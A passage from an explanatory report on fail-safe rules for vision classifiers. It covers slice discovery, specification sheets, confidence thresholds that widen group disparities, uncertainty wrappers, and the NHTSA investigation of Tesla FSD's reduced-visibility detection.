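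Some duties are already legally binding, whether or not the FDA finalises the draft. Federal regulations require labelling with adequate directions for safe use. Manufacturers must also manage risks through a quality system and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA.

### Evidence from real releases

There is little public evidence that a slice found by an algorithm has delayed or limited a release. Studies of slice discovery usually compare a model's accuracy before and after a repair, and don't follow a product through to a release decision.

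The *Gender Shades* audit is a well-documented case of subgroup results leading to new releases, though the researchers chose the groups in advance and the products were already on sale. In a follow-up, Raji and Buolamwini found that all three audited companies had released new versions, with error rates on darker-skinned women 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower than before. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still had high error rates on the same group. This difference suggests that the published results prompted the repairs, since the whole industry could have read them but the companies named in them improved the most.

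## How can a failure mode become a rule for the running system?

Developers can't always repair a failure mode or keep a system away from the conditions that cause it. They can instead have the running system check each image for those conditions and stop using the classifier's answer when they appear. An instruction of this kind is a fail-safe rule, and it has three parts:

- a condition, such as "the photograph is blurred"
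- a detector, which decides whether the condition holds for the image that has just arrived
- a fallback, which is what the system does instead of using the classifier's answer

The detector can be very simple. A clock is enough for "taken at night", and a hospital's records usually give the direction of the X-ray beam. Other conditions need a second vision model, which makes its own mistakes. For example, a rule that relied on CLIP to recognise brightly dressed pedestrians could miss most of them.

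The choice of fallback depends largely on how much time there is to respond. A hospital can send an X-ray to a radiologist, but a moving car needs another sensor, a driver who is ready to take over, or a way to slow down and stop safely. The fallback must also work in the condition that triggers it, so a second camera is little help if the trigger is fog.

### The running system doesn't know the correct answer

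Many discovered slices are hard to turn into rules because their definitions include the correct label, and a running system has only the image and the classifier's prediction. Domino, for example, uses the label even when it assigns new images to its slices.

*Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery* (Collevati, Eiter and Higuera) learns readable rules from labelled images. It describes the contents of each image as a set of facts and uses the correct labels to separate the model's failures from its successes. A program then searches for a logical rule that, together with background facts, implies all the failures and none of the successes. One failing group is utility bikes, which are rare in the training data and look like mountain bikes. A developer can use a rule about utility bikes to decide which pictures to add, and retraining on pictures chosen with such rules considerably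 reduced the model's errors. But a running system that mistakes utility bikes for mountain bikes can't reliably check whether a picture contains one. The closest condition it can check is whether the model answered "mountain bike".

Replacing the correct label with the predicted one can greatly change the error rate. In an invented example, an emergency department takes 10,000 chest X-rays of patients without a drain, 100 of whom have a collapsed lung. The classifier misses 30 of these 100 and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other patients.

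| Group of X-rays without a drain | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung is collapsed | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Classifier answers "no collapsed lung" | 9,435 | 30 | 0.3% |

The first row describes a serious failure mode, but the system can identify only the second group. Sending that whole group to a radiologist would mean withholding 94% of the answers to catch 30 mistakes. When no drain is visible, the developer could instead lower the score at which the classifier reports a collapsed lung, and accept more false alarms.

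False alarms are easier to turn into rules when they involve a label the model rarely predicts. For the classifiers that mistook orange minivans in snow for snowplows, a rule could send every snowy picture they classify as "snowplow" to a person. Some of those pictures would show real snowplows, but the total would probably be small enough to check.

### Specification sheets

*Towards Transparent Systems* (Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh, 2014) was an early attempt to write such rules automatically. It proposed that a vision system should come with a specification sheet, a short list of the circumstances in which it is likely to fail. A face recognition system's sheet might list blurred pictures, faces turned to the side, and young white women with heavy make-up.

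The method needs a trained classifier, labelled images and a list of yes-or-no attributes for each image:

1. It separates the images that the classifier got wrong from those it got right.
2. It divides the mistakes into clusters with K-means, using their attributes.
3. For each cluster, it trains a logistic regression to distinguish that cluster's images from the correctly classified ones.
4. It moves each mistake to the cluster whose regression gives it the highest score, retrains the regressions, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. This took 3.6 rounds on average.

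If x is an image's list of attributes, coded as 1 for present and −1 for absent, the regression for a cluster gives the image the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · x))

and training chooses the weights w that maximise

Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) − α Σₘ |wₘ|

where yᵢ is 1 for a mistake in the cluster and 0 for a correctly classified image. The penalty α pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. The few that remain can be read as a description: a positive weight on "blond hair" means that blond hair is part of the failure mode, and a negative weight on "male" becomes "not male". One cluster of mistakes came out as "not male, blond hair, pointy nose, high cheekbones". The method also gives more influence to attributes that most of the cluster's images share, so that the description fits the whole cluster.

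A second version repeatedly splits the mistakes to form a tree, which is quicker to use than a plain list. For a celebrity classifier, the list had about 11 clusters with seven attributes each, while the tree had about ten clusters and required four checks for each.

### Accuracy against acceptance rate

A longer sheet catches more mistakes but also leads the user to ignore more correct answers. Bansal and colleagues therefore measure accuracy against what they call frequency of use, the share of images on which the user relies on the classifier. This is the acceptance rate:

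acceptance rate = 1 − (images withheld / all images)

Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh's *Supplementary Material for Towards Transparent Systems* gives the example of a classifier that is right 70% of the time. A perfect sheet would flag the 30% of images the classifier gets wrong, so the user could accept its answers on the other 70% and they would all be right. If the user wanted answers for 85% of the images, even a perfect sheet would have to let through half the mistakes, and accuracy on those images would be 70 / 85 = 82%. Flagging images at random would leave accuracy at 70%, whatever share of the images the user accepted.

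The team tested the sheets on pictures of 60 celebrities and 37 animal species. The classifiers were weak by today's standards, with accuracies of 55% and 40%. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against acceptance rate, which is roughly the average accuracy over all acceptance rates.

| How the user decides which answers to ignore | Celebrities | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.55 | 0.39 |
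| One specification sheet, with every attribute read correctly | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| The classifier's own confidence | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Boosted decision trees trained on image features | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 21 sheets and the classifier's confidence, combined automatically | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Perfect knowledge of the mistakes | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The combined version did best, and Bansal and colleagues emphasise its advantage over confidence alone. But it is no longer a readable rule, because it estimates the attributes with other classifiers, runs each image through 21 sheets and passes the results to another trained model. A single sheet did worse than the classifier's confidence, even with a simulated user who never misjudged an attribute. The combined version's gain was also uneven. By another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, it scored 0.68 against 0.64 for confidence on celebrities,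 but both scored 0.77 on animals.

Another limitation was that people had labelled the attributes for whole categories, so every picture of a given celebrity or species had the same attributes. The sheets could therefore identify which people and animals the classifier tended to misclassify, but the experiment provides little evidence about conditions that vary from picture to picture, such as blur, which are the ones a photographer can fix.

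Untrained crowd workers judged whether pictures matched the sheets' descriptions of 24 failure modes from each collection. Their majority verdicts were right 85% of the time for celebrities and 74% for animals, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that people can understand the descriptions, but not that people who use them avoid the classifier's mistakes.

### ALERT predicts failure without a reason

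A system can also withhold answers without giving a reason. *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) introduced ALERT, which estimates from an input image how accurate a vision system is likely to be on it. The same general approach worked for several tasks, including segmentation and estimating a camera's position. It also improved a system that recognises new categories from their attributes, by predicting when the attribute estimates would be wrong.

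Such a predictor doesn't need attribute labels and can use patterns that nobody has words for. But a warning without a reason doesn't help a photographer take a better picture or an engineer choose new training data. The predictor is also harder to check. A tester can photograph a hundred blurred scenes to see whether a rule about blur works, but there is no comparable test for "images on which the model will probably fail".

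### How much a rule helps

Even a good detector may improve overall accuracy only slightly. Suppose a classifier processes 10,000 images, of which 400 belong to a known failure mode. It misclassifies 40% of those and 5% of the others, which makes 160 + 480 = 640 errors, or 6.4%. The detector correctly flags 80% of the failure-mode images and wrongly flags 3% of the others.

It withholds 320 images from the slice and 288 others, a total of 608. The classifier still answers the remaining 80 images in the slice, with 32 errors, and 9,312 others, with about 466. The error rate on accepted images is therefore 498 / 9,392 = 5.3%. In general, if the slice has nₛ images and error rate eₛ, the rest have nₒ and eₒ, the detector's recall is r and its false-alarm rate is a,

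error rate = [nₛ(1 − r)eₛ + nₒ(1 − a)eₒ] / [nₛ(1 − r) + nₒ(1 − a)]

The table compares this detector with three others.

| Recall | False alarms | Images withheld | Error rate on accepted images | Slice errors that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 296 | 5.7% | 80 |
| 80% | 3% | 608 | 5.3% | 32 |
| 95% | 10% | 1,340 | 5.1% | 8 |
| 100% | 0% | 400 | 5.0% | 0 |

No detector for this slice can bring the error rate much below 5%, because three quarters of the errors are outside the slice. The number of errors in the slice that still get past the detector is a better measure of success. If each of those errors could injure someone, 32 may be too many, and the developer might choose the detector that withholds 1,340 images.

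The result also depends on the fallback. Among the 608 withheld images, the classifier would have made about 142 mistakes. If a person reviews them and is wrong on 10%, or 61 images, the whole system makes about 559 errors instead of 640. If the person is wrong on more than 23%, the rule increases the total number of errors.

### Confidence thresholds can widen the gap

Many systems use a simpler rule that doesn't mention any failure mode: withhold the answer when the classifier's confidence is low. Researchers call this selective classification. For a classifier with two possible answers, a common measure of confidence is

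c = ½ log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability the classifier gives its chosen answer. A probability of 50% gives c = 0, and 88% gives about 1. The system accepts the answer if c is at least some threshold τ.

Selective classification usually raises average accuracy, but it can lower accuracy on a failing group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) tested this on three image datasets and two text datasets, all with known spurious correlations. One dataset contained 156,848 chest X-rays, and the models had to recognise fluid around the lung. The group of particular concern was patients who had fluid but no chest tube or other device, and so might be untreated.

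Average accuracy rose on all five collections as the models withheld more answers. On the worst group, the results varied:

- On celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise hair colour, accuracy fell. The more confident the model was about a portrait in this group, the more likely it was to be wrong.
- On the chest X-rays, Waterbirds and a collection of online comments, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
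- On a collection of sentence pairs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model withheld half its answers. But accuracy on the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew.

To see whether confidence was at least neutral between groups, the team compared each model with an imaginary one that gave as many right and as many wrong answers as the real one, but chose which answers to withhold without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse on the worst group. Measuring confidence another way, by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, gave similar results.

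The explanation is how confident the models are when they are wrong. Jones and colleagues define an answer's margin as c if right and −c if wrong, so a threshold removes the answers with margins near zero. This helps if most mistakes are made with low confidence, but the worst groups had unusually many high-confidence mistakes. The bicycle example shows the effect with invented numbers.

| Photographs | Right and wrong, all answers | Accuracy | Right and wrong, accepted answers | Accuracy |
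|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 890 and 10 | 98.9% | 850 and 2 | 99.8% |
| Night | 60 and 40 | 60% | 30 and 30 | 50% |
| All | 950 and 50 | 95% | 880 and 32 | 96.5% |

The threshold removes eight of the ten daylight mistakes. At night it removes only ten of the 40 mistakes, and it also removes half of the correct answers.

The team also proved that, if a group's margins are spread symmetrically, its accuracy without a threshold and the shape of the spread determine whether withholding more answers steadily raises or steadily lowers the accuracy of the remaining answers. For example, if the margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, accuracy is 69% with no threshold, 82% at τ = 1 and 91% at τ = 2. With a mean of −0.5 and the same standard deviation, accuracy starts at 31% and falls to 18% and then 9%. Real margins are less regular, which may be why accuracy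 on some groups rose and then fell.

Withholding answers worked much better for models trained with group DRO, which focuses training on the worst-performing group. Their accuracy was already similar across groups, and withholding answers raised it in every group. But a developer who has the group labels this training needs already knows about the failure mode, and can also write an explicit rule for it.

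A named rule can catch confident mistakes because it applies to every image that meets its condition, but it has its own fairness problem. If a face recognition system withholds its answers for darker-skinned women, they will be misidentified less often but will have to wait for a human check that other people avoid. The developer should therefore report both accuracy and acceptance rate for each group.

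### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertainty wrappers

Neither a named rule nor a confidence threshold is designed for conditions that the developer never considered. For these, some systems measure how unlike the training data an image is. A simple detector of unfamiliar inputs compares the embedding z of the new image with the embeddings zᵢ of the training images and withholds the answer if

minᵢ ‖z − zᵢ‖ > d

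where d is a cut-off that the developer chooses. This could catch a photograph from a broken camera or a scan of the wrong part of the body. It may do nothing for a familiar kind of image on which the model fails, such as an X-ray of an untreated collapsed lung, which looks much like thousands of X-rays in the training data. It can also withhold unusual images that the model handles perfectly well.

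| Type of check | What the developer needs | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named rule | A confirmed failure mode and a detector for it | Confident mistakes in a known condition | Failures that nobody has found |
| Confidence threshold | The classifier's probabilities | Hesitant mistakes of any kind | Confident mistakes, including many caused by shortcuts |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | The training images or a summary of them | Images unlike the training data | Failures on ordinary-looking images |

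A system can combine these checks by withholding an answer when any one of them is triggered, but each added check lowers the acceptance rate.

An uncertainty wrapper, developed by Michael Kläs and colleagues, makes named conditions more precise by attaching an error estimate to every answer. It needs no access to the vision model's internals and uses factors that the system can measure while running, such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens. A decision tree divides labelled test images by these factors into groups with different error rates. For each group, the wrapper calculates an upper limit on the error rate at a chosen level of confidence. When a new image arrives, the wrapper finds the matching group and returns its limit with the model's answer. A separate component checks whether the image falls within the system's intended use.

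The limits follow from the same binomial calculation as the release tests in the previous section. Suppose that a system may use an answer only if the error rate is below 5% with 95% confidence:

| Conditions | Test images | Mistakes | Observed error rate | Upper limit | Use the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 628 | 2 | 0.3% | 1% | Yes |
| Day, rain | 93 | 1 | 1.1% | 5% | Yes |
| Night, rain | 29 | 0 | 0% | 10% | No |

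The model made no mistakes on the 29 images taken at night in the rain, but that is too few to rule out an error rate of nearly 10%, so the system withholds the answer. Unlike a specification sheet, the wrapper uses only factors that are available without the correct label. But it gives every image in a group the same limit. If blur causes the errors and isn't among the factors, sharp and blurred photographs taken in the same weather will get the same limit.

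### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

A current US investigation concerns a fail-safe rule in millions of cars. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that uses only cameras to perceive the road, and the driver has to supervise it. When Tesla began removing radar from the system in mid-2021, it also introduced software to detect when glare, fog, airborne dust or other causes of poor visibility degrade the cameras' performance. In this rule, the condition is reduced visibility, the detector is the software, and the fallback is a warning to the driver, who has to take over.

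The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 to assess whether Tesla's FSD could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. The evaluation began with four reported crashes. By March 2026 the number had risen to nine, one of them fatal, and NHTSA opened an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The agency must take this step before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

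In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing a software update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

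A warning can come too late to help. If the software needs one second to issue a warning and the driver needs two seconds to react, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) covers 90 metres before it starts to brake. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 30² / (2 × 7) = 64 metres to stop. If dust hides a stationary vehicle until it is 80 metres away, the driver can't stop in time unless the software warns earlier, in response to the dust itself.

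The detector and the driving software also depend on the same cameras, so one cause can make both fail. A separate sensor such as radar would be less affected by glare. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, requests all materials related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to changes in the detection software.

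The letter's other requests cover each part of the rule. For the condition, NHTSA asks which kinds of reduced visibility the system can't recognise. For the detector, it asks for the numbers of true alarms, false alarms, correct detections and missed detections, the thresholds, and how many training and test examples show fog, glare or dust. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise a problem, warn the driver and disengage. Finally, it asks about changes that reduced unnecessary braking and whether they caused the system to miss more real problems.

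The agency asks about the fallback to the driver, including why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks whether public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, are accurate, such as Tesla's statement that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes that may be slower to take over when a warning appears.

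The nine crashes raise serious concerns, but we can't tell from them how often the rule fails, because the public documents don't give the number of times it worked. NHTSA says crashes may also have been under-reported, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for those with FSD engaged.

The investigation has not yet found a defect. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the letter's 24 requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the individual crashes, changes to the system and driver alerts. In early December, the case still appeared to be open, with no recall announced. The agency was examining six more incidents that might be related.

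### Rules go out of date

A fail-safe rule fits a particular model, so a new version of the model can make it useless. Suppose a model mistakes orange minivans in snow for snowplows, and the developer withholds the answer "snowplow" for orange vehicles in snow. If the next version calls those minivans "tractors", the rule no longer catches them. If it recognises them correctly, the rule only wastes reviewers' time on real snowplows. The developer therefore has to retest the rule whenever the model, the detector or the camera changes.

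Tesla's case shows how hard it can be to keep track of whether a threshold still suits the software. Tesla has said that "direct photon counting", a new way of processing the cameras' signals, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If so, a threshold set for the older processing may now be wrong, and NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted its thresholds for the change. The agency also asks for the software version and updates in each car that crashed. In March, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the updated detection software or which vehicles had it.

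A rule can also become less effective when the model stays the same but the incoming images change. In the earlier example, 4% of the 10,000 images belonged to the failing slice. If that share rises to 20% in winter, the same detector withholds 1,840 images instead of 608, so reviewers have three times as much work and may become less careful. The error rate on accepted images rises from 5.3% to 6.7%, and 160 slice errors pass instead of 32.

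A sudden rise in the number of withheld images is an easy warning sign to monitor, but a fall is ambiguous, because the condition may have become rarer or the detector may have started missing it. Reviewing the withheld images can't show which, since the missed cases are among the accepted ones. A random sample of accepted images will contain few of them. In the original example, 32 of the 9,392 accepted images were slice errors, so a sample of 500 would contain fewer than two on average. It is more efficient to collect images of the condition independently of the detector, for example by using weather records to find journeys through fog, and then count how many the detector flags.
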